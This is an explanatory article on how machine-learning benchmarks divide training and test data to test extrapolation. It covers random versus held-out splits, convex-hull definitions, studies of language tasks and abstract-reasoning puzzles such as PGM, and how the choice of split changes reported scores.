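# Testing whether neural networks extrapolate: how benchmarks divide training and test data

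## What does it mean for a neural network to extrapolate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the correct answers on a collection of examples, the training set. A good match there is weak evidence that the network will do well on new examples, because a network with enough weights can store the training set. Developers therefore set aside other examples, the test set, and measure accuracy on those. Most also keep a validation set for choosing settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. The validation set must be separate from the test set, because each choice based on a score fits the network a little to the examples used to compute that score.

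The usual way to produce these sets is a random split, which assigns each example to a set by chance. This method assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one probability distribution and no draw affects another. If this holds, the test score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further examples from the same source, but not on examples from other sources. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. They also list many studies in which networks with top scores on random splits failed on longer sentences, new combinations of familiar words, or text from another genre.

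Extrapolation is, roughly, prediction outside the region that the training data cover. Defining "region" and "cover" exactly takes some work, and whether a given network extrapolates can depend on the definition.

Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution factors into p(x), how often each input turns up, and p(y|x), which answer goes with it. Under covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Under concept shift p(y|x) changes: "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, to use an example from Hupkes and colleagues. Label shift usually means that the mix of answers changes while the inputs belonging to each answer look as before, as when a disease becomes more common but keeps its symptoms. (Confusingly,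 Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most others call concept shift.)

Tests of extrapolation mostly measure how a network handles covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and test but the correct answer for any given input does not. A wrong answer on the test therefore counts as the network's mistake. If the correct answers changed too, it would be unclear what counted as good generalisation.

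### Four ways to split one task

Take the task of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, few enough to list, and nobody disputes the rule. A benchmark designer could divide them in any of these ways:

| Split | What goes into the test set | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Pairs picked by chance | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| By property | Every pair in which either number has a 7 in the tens place, such as 74 + 20 | 8,100 | 1,900 |
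| By size | Every pair with a sum of 100 or more, such as 60 + 55 | 5,050 | 4,950 |
| By combination | Every pair of one number in the thirties and one in the forties, such as 34 + 45 | 9,800 | 200 |

The property, size and combination splits are held-out splits. Hupkes and colleagues describe a general way to make them, which is to choose a property τ of the data and a rule f(τ) that returns true or false to assign each example to training or test. Here τ is the tens digit for the property split, the sum for the size split, and the pair of tens digits for the combination split.

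In both the random split and the combination split, the two numbers of a test pair never appear together in that order in training. The splits differ in whether similar pairs remain in training. If the random split removes 34 + 45, close neighbours such as 34 + 44 and 35 + 45 most likely remain. The combination split removes the whole block of sums containing 34 + 45, so 34 and 45 appear in training only in sums outside that block.

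### Range, support and convex hull

In the simplest definition, a network extrapolates when a test value is below the smallest training value or above the largest, and interpolates when the value is between them.

A stricter definition uses the support, the set of inputs that have a non-zero probability under the training distribution. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) sort test distributions by their relation to this set. Some share the training support but weight it differently, for instance when large numbers are rare in training and common in the test. If the ratio of test density to training density stays bounded, there are mathematical guarantees on the error. Other test distributions are out-of-support, meaning that they give probability to inputs that have none in training. On those inputs, a network's predictions can be arbitrarily poor unless its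 designers build in further knowledge of the problem. In a special case called out-of-combination, each component of the input lies within its own training support but their combination does not.

This special case matters because it is sometimes solvable. Suppose the answers form a table with one row for each first number and one column for each second number. If the table has a simple enough structure (a low-rank matrix), the known blocks determine the missing one. Addition has such a structure: 34 + 45 equals (34 + 20) + (10 + 45) − (10 + 20), and all three sums on the right are in the training set of the combination split. Netanyahu and colleagues use this by rewriting an out-of-support input as a known training point plus a known difference, which turns it into a new combination of familiar parts. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) likewise addresses unseen combinations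 of values that each occur in training, with drug combinations as one application. Both methods work because researchers assumed the right structure, which the data alone do not supply.

The third definition is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, a rubber band stretched around the points traces its boundary. A network interpolates at points inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates at points outside it.

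The definitions can classify the same test pair in the toy task differently. Each pair is a point on a 100-by-100 grid. In the property split, the test pairs lie inside the hull, because all four corners of the grid remain in training, and 74 lies inside the range from 0 to 99, but the pairs are outside the support. The combination split also leaves its test pairs inside the hull and outside the support. In the size split, every test pair lies outside the hull, although every number from 0 to 99 occurs in training (99 occurs once in each position, paired with 0). So in this split, 60 + 55 is interpolation if the variable is the first number and extrapolation if the variable is the sum.

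### Why almost every new point lies outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) concluded in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when data has more than about 100 dimensions, a test example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, and so almost always counts as extrapolation under the hull definition.

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. If each example consists of 100 independent measurements that follow the standard normal distribution, a new example typically lies about 10 units from the centre, the square root of 100. The farthest of 10,000 training examples, projected onto the line from the centre to the new one, reaches only about 4 units, so the new example is well outside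 the hull. Yet it has a 98% chance of falling within the training range on all 100 individual measurements.

The number of training points needed to enclose a new point can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. As a rough guide, this threshold is about 11 trillion points for d = 100.

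Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a network's internal representation of photographs is more orderly than random points in a ball. They took ResNet18, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and randomly selected some of the 512 numbers it uses to represent each image. With 10 numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

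They also argue that natural images may vary along only a few underlying dimensions without this making interpolation likely. The dimension that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, and a curve can span many flat dimensions even though a single number locates any point on it. The corners of a cube are an extreme case, since an eight-dimensional cube has 256 corners and each lies outside the hull of the other 255.

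Parts of this were already known. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) noted that generalising on data of high intrinsic dimension requires extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) noted that the convex hull of the training data is useless as a criterion once the dimensions outnumber the examples. Balestriero and colleagues added that networks perform extremely well on test sets that lie almost entirely outside the hull, so whether data falls inside or outside it has little bearing on how well they generalise.

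Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but disputes the inference that networks do not interpolate. He trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), then compressed the 128 activities of the last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces its input to a few units and reconstructs it. Eight units, or in some cases four, were enough to preserve classification accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did.

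It is unclear how far this carries over to larger networks, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) still finds significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space. The results do not really conflict, because hull membership depends on the coordinates, and a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point from outside to inside. A claim that a network extrapolates is therefore incomplete until it names a variable, as in "sums above 99" or "sentences longer than any in training." *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) does this by describing each task with a set of parameters and counting a task as out-of-support when its parameters lie more than a fixed distance from those of every training task.

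### What a rule predicts and what memorising predicts

Much of the motive for holding out a digit or a combination comes from an older argument about minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against the proposal that the mind is, at the level of thought, a neural network of the kind then popular. They pointed to two features of human language and thinking.

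Productivity is the capacity to handle an unlimited number of cases with finite means. For example, someone who knows addition can in principle work out any sum, limited only by time, attention and paper. Treating a capacity as productive rules out explaining it as a stored list of every input with its output.

Systematicity means that people who have certain abilities also have related ones. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller with a phrase book may be able to say only one of these, since one can learn any line of it without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that both sentences consist of the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning to both (the principle of compositionality). They argued that the networks of the day had no such parts, and that nothing in their design prevented one from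 representing the first sentence without being able to represent the second. Critics agreed that systematicity needs explaining but denied that it settles what the mind is made of. Fodor and Pylyshyn's lasting contribution to benchmark design is two tests, size splits for productivity and combination splits for systematicity. Researchers later used data sets such as SCAN, a collection of artificial commands, to run both tests on networks.

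On the toy task, a learner that uses the rule of column addition (add the units, carry if necessary, add the tens) should score about equally well on all four splits, because the rule doesn't depend on whether 34 has ever appeared next to 45.

Pure lookup fails on all four splits because no test pair is stored. A more worrying kind of memorisation also uses close neighbours, for example by copying the answer of the nearest stored pair. On the random split, a learner that does this is typically off by 1, and if it averages the stored answers on either side of the gap, it is often exactly right. Copying can miss by 5 on the combination split and by 10 on the property split. The errors are much larger on the size split, where the nearest stored pair to 99 + 99 is 49 + 50, so the learner answers 99 instead of 198. A learner that memorises in this way should therefore score high on the random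 split and lower on the others, with its worst results on large sums.

The contrast between the two splits is less clear in real networks. If the two numbers enter the network as quantities, a straight line from 69 + 20 to 80 + 20 passes through the correct answer for 74 + 20, so the property split detects very few failures to extrapolate. If they enter as separate digits, with one input for each digit in each place, the input for a 7 in the tens place is never active during training, and the network can't handle it by interpolating between 6 and 8. The size split also has a weakness, because its training set contains no three-digit answers. A learner could acquire a good rule for sums up to 99 that makes no provision for a hundreds column.

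Experiments in this field differ in more than the split. Hupkes and colleagues propose five axes for comparing them, which they applied to 619 experiments from 449 papers. The first is the motivation, which can be practical, cognitive, related to fairness, or "intrinsic", meaning that the experiment tests whether the model learned the intended task. The second is the type of generalisation, which can be compositional, structural, or across tasks, languages or domains, and also includes robustness. The third is the type of data shift. The fourth is the source of the shift, which ranges from natural differences between text collections to fully generated data. The fifth is the locus, meaning the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs. The combination split of the addition task would count as an intrinsically motivated test of compositional generalisation, with a covariate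 shift in fully generated data between training and test. When the locus is between a large language model's pretraining and the test, the experimenter often cannot verify that there is a shift, because the training data are not public. Hupkes and colleagues classify such cases as "assumed shift".

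## Why does a random split overstate how well a model generalises?

A score on a random split measures accuracy on further examples from the same source, so it misleads when people read it as accuracy on the task in general. Nearly every test example closely resembles some training examples, so a model can often answer by copying their answers. The two sets also share any accidental regularities that come from the collection's particular authors, dates and topics.

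### Close relatives in the training set

In the addition task, a test pair from the interior of the grid, such as 34 + 45, has four immediate neighbours, which differ from it by 1 in one of the two numbers. If 80% of all pairs are randomly assigned to training, each neighbour has a 20% chance of being in the test set, and the chance that all four are there is 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. The pair therefore has a 99.84% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in training. Of the roughly 1,900 interior pairs in the test set, about three have no immediate neighbour in training.

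If 34 + 45 is in the test set, a learner can get exactly the right sum by averaging the answers to 33 + 45 and 35 + 45. This works for 87% of interior test pairs, because training contains both neighbours on at least one of the two axes. The learner can also copy the answer to 35 + 44 or 33 + 46, which have the same sum as 34 + 45, and at least one of them is in training 96% of the time. A learner could therefore score around 90% on the random split without ever carrying a digit. But in the combination split, 64 of the 100 pairs in each held-out block have no immediate neighbour in training.

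Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran this comparison on GPT-2, a small language model. They trained it further on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70% of the pairs, it got 100% of the rest right. They then held out a square of 441 pairs centred on 50 + 50 and trained a fresh copy on everything else, more than 95% of the data. This copy answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed towards the middle. It did worse than the first copy despite having more training data, because the missing pairs were all in one place.

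Larger squares lowered the accuracy further. The failures disappeared at a side length of 10, so the blocks in the combination split are probably too small to detect GPT-2's reliance on neighbouring examples. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of hole when they extended the numbers to 200 and 500, and when they tested the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. These models are now old, and the result doesn't settle how current ones add. But it does show that a model can score perfectly on a random split while relying heavily on nearby examples.

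In morphological inflection, a model receives a dictionary form (a lemma) and a grammatical description, such as "walk" and "past tense", and must produce "walked". Here, too, a random split can put related items on both sides, with "walks" and "walking" in training and "walked" in the test. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, split the data by lemma instead. Accuracy fell by as much as 95 points in languages with little data, and by about 10 points on average in languages with plenty. *Morphological Inflection* (2023) adds that uncontrolled sampling favours easy test items, whose lemma and grammatical features both occur in training, and that the amount of overlap varies widely between splits. The problem also occurs outside language. In *ReLaG* (2026), 98.4% of the peptides in a random test set had a close relative in training, and predictions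 correlated with true values at 0.86 on that set but 0.74 on data representing real use.

### Accidental regularities

*We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) gives an example from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with a part-of-speech label on every word. Researchers usually split it by section, which puts fifteen occurrences of "asbestos" in a single training document and only one in the test set. A random split would scatter that document's sentences across both sets, so when the word appeared in the test set, it would usually have appeared in the training set too. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that this is why programs that assign the labels scored slightly higher on random splits than on the usual one.

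Learning to label "asbestos" is at least useful elsewhere, but other regularities are harmful outside the collection. In *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, Kuhnle (2020) describes a medical model that learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because doctors had treated these patients intensively. A random split puts it in both the training and test sets, so a model that learns it gets a better test score. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs treatment would send home patients who need it. Asthma is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not part of the intended rule.

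### Seven language tasks, scored on new text

Measuring the overstatement requires data from outside the collection. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, obtained such data for seven language tasks:

- labelling the part of speech of each word
- identifying a word that occurs in a sentence, from the sentence's internal representation in the language model BERT
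- detecting from the same kind of representation whether someone has swapped two adjacent words
- writing a headline for a news article from its first sentence
- estimating how much correction a machine translation needs
- predicting the emoji in a tweet
- sorting news headlines by genre

Søgaard and colleagues compared three ways of dividing each collection, as well as the standard split where one existed. The first was a random split, averaged over several draws. The second put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set. The third was an adversarial split, meant to make the training and test sets as different as possible in Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Finding the split that maximises it is computationally infeasible for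 large collections, so they approximated it by picking a sentence at random, putting its nearest neighbours in the test set and training on the rest. The held-out neighbours resemble the square that Hu and colleagues cut out of the addition grid.

The point of comparison was the models' performance on new samples of the kind of text a user would expect them to handle. The part-of-speech model, trained on the Wall Street Journal, had to label articles from the news agency Xinhua. For the two BERT tasks, the training data and the new samples came from different collections of books. For tweets and the two news tasks, the new samples were more recent, and for translation they came from a second, unofficial test set.

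Raw accuracies are hard to compare across different test sets, so Søgaard and colleagues report error reduction:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's performance and p_b is the performance of a baseline that guesses at random (or, for headline writing, copies the input sentence). The denominator is the baseline's error, so r is the share of that error the system removes. If guessing gets 50% right and the system gets 90%, r is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. r is 0 if the system matches the baseline and negative if it does worse.

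| Task | Random | Long sentences | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word identification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Translation quality (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
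| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The scores in the translation row are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), which measure the typical size of a mistake. Higher scores are therefore worse, and 0.767 on new samples is the worst result in the row.

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks. The gap was largest for swapped words, where r, the reduction in error relative to guessing, was 0.808 on random splits, 0.706 on adversarial splits and 0.450 on new samples. If guessing gets half the answers right on this task, accuracy was about 90% on random splits and between 72% and 73% on new samples.

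Across the tasks, the mean squared difference from the new-sample score was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for long-sentence splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. These averages are rough guides at best, because they combine translation errors with error reductions, which are in different units, and because the swapped-words task alone contributes more than half of the total for random splits. Without the translation task, the published scores give about 0.014 for both adversarial and long-sentence splits, and 0.033 for random splits. Random splits therefore still match the new-sample score least well, but adversarial splits no longer match it better than long-sentence splits do.

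One could object that new samples from another newspaper or set of books measure a change of source, which a random split isn't meant to measure. Søgaard and colleagues tried to keep that change small. For part-of-speech labelling, they trained a simple classifier to tell the validation sentences from other text by its common words. It was right 64% of the time against the official test set and 69% against Xinhua, so the new text was only slightly easier to tell apart. They concede that differences between human annotators might explain the gap on this task, but no such differences affect the other six tasks. The objection is stronger for swapped words, where the largest gap in the study followed a switch between book collections. Someone who needs a model only for books like those in the first collection could reasonably ignore that gap.

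The choice of split can also change which system looks better. The part-of-speech program's final component was a conditional random field (CRF), which scores the whole sequence of labels together. On random splits, the program scored 0.962 with the CRF and 0.952 without it. On the Xinhua articles, it scored 0.927 with the CRF and 0.930 without it, a statistically significant difference in the other direction. A developer who relied on random splits would have kept the CRF, which made the program worse on new text.

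### Why adversarial splits were still too easy

Adversarial splits overestimated performance on new samples in four of the seven tasks: part-of-speech labelling, swapped words, translation quality and news classification. The long-sentence splits did so in five.

An adversarial split can only rearrange examples that someone has already collected. Even if it puts the most unusual tenth of the Wall Street Journal in the test set, those examples still share the newspaper's house style and the topics of its period. New text can differ from the training data in ways that nothing in the original collection does.

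Søgaard and colleagues point to the many ways language varies and to its drift over time. They tested the effect of drift on headline writing. They trained three copies of the same model on similar amounts of text, taken from 1994–1998, from 1999–2003, or at random from the whole period, and had each write headlines for articles from 2004. They scored the headlines with ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words shared with the real headline. The model trained on the older text scored 0.161, the one trained on the newer text 0.208, and the one trained on the random sample 0.205. Copying the article's first sentence scores 0.110, so using training data five years older removed about half of the model's advantage over copying.

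Part of the drop came from spelling, as "U.S." gave way to "US" in headlines over those years. The expected output changed for the same input. Reweighting or rearranging old inputs can't simulate that, because it only changes how often each input appears, which is known as covariate shift. No split of the 1994–1998 headlines could show that "US" was about to take over. Søgaard and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that covariate shift alone explains the errors on new data. They recommend several independently collected test sets, or several biased splits where new data are unavailable.

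Biased splits can also underestimate performance on new data. On emoji prediction, the model scored below random guessing on the adversarial split (−0.040) but above it on the new tweets (0.091). The long-sentence split gave a higher score than the random split on the same task, perhaps because longer tweets contain more clues. An adversarial score is therefore neither a lower bound on real performance nor a reliable estimate of it.

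### When a random split is the right choice

Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits to address a different problem. For years, researchers had ranked part-of-speech taggers on one standard split of the Penn Treebank, and papers that didn't improve on the best score were rarely published. Some of the top-ranked taggers might therefore have been better suited to that test set but no better in general.

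They retrained six programs published between 2000 and 2018. On the standard split, the published ranking held. They then drew twenty random splits and counted how often each program significantly beat the one ranked just below it. Most of the rankings were stable, but the Stanford tagger's lead over a program called LAPOS was not. The Stanford tagger had won by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, but it won significantly on only one of the twenty random splits and came out behind on two. On a re-annotated version of the text, it never won significantly and came out behind on fourteen. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, repeated the comparison with 200 measurements per program and estimated a probability of over 80% that the two are practically equivalent.

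Repeated random splits are good at exposing this kind of luck, but they can't expose an error that all of them share. Twenty random splits of the Wall Street Journal all sample the same newspaper, so averaging over more of them gives a more precise estimate of performance on that newspaper. Szymański and Gorman themselves say that their estimates are valid only if the data sets are a representative sample of a coherent population. Søgaard and colleagues reply that in practice the data sets are not, and their result for the CRF supports this.

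When the condition holds, few methods estimate error better than a random split. *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2026), a paper on insurance data, describes random sampling as the easiest way to get an unbiased error estimate, provided that test observations follow the true distribution. The remaining uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the test set's size. For a model that is 90% accurate, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 2,000 independent test examples, and halving it takes 8,000. An adversarial split of the same data would only bias the estimate.

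Kuhnle argues that whether a random split is suitable depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising speech, so a developer collects representative recordings and tests on similar ones. A random split suits that purpose. It does not suit a test of counting the objects in a picture, because counting has explicit rules and anyone who claims that a model can count expects it to handle pictures unlike those in training. Even when the test data is meant to resemble the training data, a close match is hard to achieve. Kuhnle cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two popular image collections by carefully following the original procedures and found that every model they tested scored substantially lower. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and likewise concluded that the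 right split depends on the purpose. Søgaard had argued against random splits six years earlier.

The choice of splitting method sometimes has little effect on the score. In *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, Tan and Grellois (2026) compared six methods on fifteen public data sets. One of the methods, their own, makes the training and test data as similar as possible. The average score (weighted F1, which combines precision and recall) ranged only from 0.849 to 0.874 across the methods. On two medical data sets, all six methods gave a perfect score of 1.000.

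Tan and Grellois conclude that the choice of split matters little when the data are easy to classify or the data set is very large. Their results support the claim about easy data better than the claim about large data sets, because scores on their largest data set, with 253,680 health records, ranged from 0.683 to 0.897 depending on the split. They used a single random seed, so some differences between methods may be due to chance. On Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, the gap between scores of 1.000 and 0.911 is a difference of four flowers.

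## What happens when a property, a range of values or a pairing of properties is held out?

GPT-2 added perfectly on a random split but failed in the middle of a block of sums missing from its training data. Generated pictures allow finer tests of this kind, because the program that draws them controls every property and can keep any value or combination of values out of the training set. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used such a program to compare eight splits of one visual task.

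### Puzzles built from triples

Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1936. Eight pictures fill a three-by-three grid except for the bottom-right square. The solver picks the missing picture from eight options, so random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time. In an easy puzzle, the number of shapes increases along each row, and the correct option continues that increase.

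One to four triples of the form [relation, object, attribute] define each puzzle. The objects are shapes and lines. The attributes are size, type, colour (a shade of grey), position and number. There are five relations:

- Progression: the values increase along a row or column.
- OR, AND and XOR: the third picture follows from the other two. With XOR on position, for example, it has a shape wherever exactly one of the other two pictures has one.
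- Consistent union: the three pictures draw on a common set, such as circle, square and triangle, in any order.

The triple [progression, shape, colour] means that the shade of the shapes increases steadily. Some combinations, such as a progression on line type, make no sense, and excluding them leaves 29 possible triples. Attributes outside the chosen triples often vary at random as a distraction.

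Each of the eight splits, which Barrett and colleagues call regimes, has 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles.

| Regime | What training leaves out | What the test puzzles contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | New pictures, any triples |
| Interpolation | Odd-numbered values of colour and size | Only the odd-numbered values |
| Extrapolation | The upper half of the values of colour and size | Only the upper half |
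| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 possible pairs of attributes | One of the 4 pairs |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 possible pairs of triples | At least one of the 40 pairs |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | At least one of the 7 triples |
| Held-out line-type | Every triple about the type of lines | At least one such triple |
| Held-out shape-colour | Every triple about the colour of shapes | At least one such triple |

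The neutral regime is a random split. Colour and size have ten values each, so interpolation and extrapolation both withhold five values and differ in where those values lie. (The interpolation regime isn't quite pure, since one of the five values is at the end of the scale, a step outside the training range.)

### Which kinds of novelty the network handled

Barrett and colleagues designed a model for these puzzles, the Wild Relation Network (WReN). A small image network turns the eight given pictures and one candidate answer into nine lists of numbers, one for each picture. A second network compares the lists two at a time, and a third turns the sum of the comparisons into a score. The model repeats this for every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. In the neutral regime it got 62.6% right, against 42.0% for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network.

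They also trained a version of WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as a string of twelve yes-or-no values. They call these strings symbolic explanations, which overstates what the strings contain. If a puzzle has a progression on the colour of shapes and XOR on the type of lines, the string marks progression, XOR, shape, line, colour and type as present but does not record which relation belongs to which object.

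As a control, they trained a ResNet-50 on the eight candidate answers without the rest of the puzzle. This context-blind network can score above chance (12.5%) only if the candidate answers themselves contain clues to the correct one.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Validation puzzles follow the same distribution as the training puzzles, so the drop from validation to test measures how much the novelty of the test puzzles reduces accuracy.

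| Regime | WReN, validation | WReN, test | With explanations, validation | With explanations, test | Context-blind, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 22.4 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 | 18.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 12.7 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 | 15.0 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 | 11.6 |
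| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 | 14.1 |

WReN generalized best to new values between familiar ones, losing 14.6 points of accuracy. In the extrapolation regime, which withholds just as many values, it lost 52.1 points and fell close to chance. Because the puzzles in the two regimes have the same abstract structure, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to perceive inputs outside the range it was trained on.

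New pairings of familiar triples gave intermediate results. WReN stayed well above both chance and the context-blind control, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that it had not simply memorised each combination of triples. But it lost about 20 points in both regimes, so it was far from combining triples freely.

WReN did much worse when the triple itself was new, even though each of its parts had appeared in training. For example, a network might be trained on progressions on size and XOR on colour, then tested on a progression on colour. WReN solved 19.0% of such puzzles. When training excluded every triple about the type of lines or the colour of shapes, WReN scored the same as the control that was never shown the puzzle.

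Those last two regimes are harder than they look. In the shape-colour regime, the colour of shapes never affects the answer during training and often varies at random. A network can therefore do well in training by learning to ignore it, but the test requires using it. Barrett and colleagues say that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes. That seems right, but unlike the network, the person would not have just worked through 1.2 million puzzles in which the colour of shapes never mattered.

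Training on explanations helped mainly with new pairings. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out triple pairs. In the extrapolation regime, explanations raised accuracy by 24 points on the validation puzzles, which resemble the training puzzles, but lowered it by almost 2 points on the test puzzles, which use new values.

The control scored 22.4% in the neutral regime, so the answer options alone contained some information about the correct answer. This problem was more serious in RAVEN, a later collection of similar puzzles. In most held-out regimes the control scored near chance, so such leaks can't explain WReN's results on interpolation or new pairings.

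### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Slot Abstractors*, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) compared their model with ten earlier ones, including WReN. The "best earlier model" in the table varies by regime, and some models have no results for some regimes.

| Regime | WReN (2018) | Best earlier model | Slot Abstractor (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 98.2 | 91.5 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
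| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 67.8 | 78.3 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 32.1 | 20.4 |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4 | 30.1 | 16.7 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5 | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 29.0 | 39.3 |

A model's score on the neutral regime, which splits the data at random, was a poor predictor of its scores on the other regimes. MLRN, one of the earlier models, scored 98.0% on the neutral regime, 35 points more than WReN, but its scores on interpolation (57.8%) and extrapolation (14.9%) were lower than WReN's.

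The Slot Abstractor first divides each picture into "slots", each ideally representing one object. It then measures how similar the objects' features are and passes only these similarities and the objects' positions to the later stages. Mondal and colleagues expected this to help with unfamiliar features, since two objects can match in shade even if the shade is new.

The results partly support this. The model's accuracy did not drop on interpolation, and its 39.3% on extrapolation was the best score in the comparison. However, Mondal and colleagues had used pictures from the neutral regime, which contain every shade and size, to pre-train the part of the model that finds objects. The withheld values were therefore probably new only to the part that reasons about the puzzle. They argue that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task either. That is reasonable, but the pre-training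 makes the extrapolation test easier than the one used for WReN. They also trained only one model per regime, so we don't know how much the scores vary by chance.

The multiple-choice format may limit what models learn. Song and Yuan (2025) argue in *Johnny* that models trained to pick the right option rely heavily on the wrong options they see, and that each puzzle's options cover too few of the possible mistakes. Their method therefore gives the model extra wrong answers to reject, built from a learned set of picture components.

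Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, tested fourteen models on A-I-RAVEN, a related set of puzzles with ten held-out regimes. Their own model, PoNG, had the best score in nine of the ten. It got 95.9% right on the corresponding puzzles without a held-out rule. Its accuracy then depended on how much training withheld:

- one rule for colour: 70.0% to 81.4%
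- the rules for one attribute: 59.4% to 80.3%
- the rules for two attributes: 32.1% to 44.7%

The code that generated the original puzzles is not public, which makes it harder for researchers to create further regimes. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) used a reconstruction with fewer values for some attributes.

### Three splits of generated images

A puzzle tests perception and reasoning together, so a failure could come from either. Simpler experiments ask a network only to reconstruct an image or name its properties. Two common collections are dSprites, which has 737,280 images of a flat shape on a plain background, and 3D Shapes, which shows a solid object in a coloured room. Both contain every combination of their properties, so researchers can remove any block they like. Tonnaer, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, lists three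 splits that follow earlier work by Montero and colleagues:

| Split | Left out of dSprites | Left out of 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses that are small, turned by 120° to 240° and towards the right | Cylinders of the largest size in one orientation, with floor, wall and object all in the upper half of the hue range |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half | All oblong objects in the upper half of the hue range |
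| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | All images with the floor in the upper half of the hue range |

Recombination to element leaves out only images that meet several conditions at once, so similar images remain in training, such as the same small ellipse in the same place but turned by 100°. Recombination to range is more like the combination split of the addition task. Its training set includes squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right. In the extrapolation split, the training set has no shapes on the right at all.

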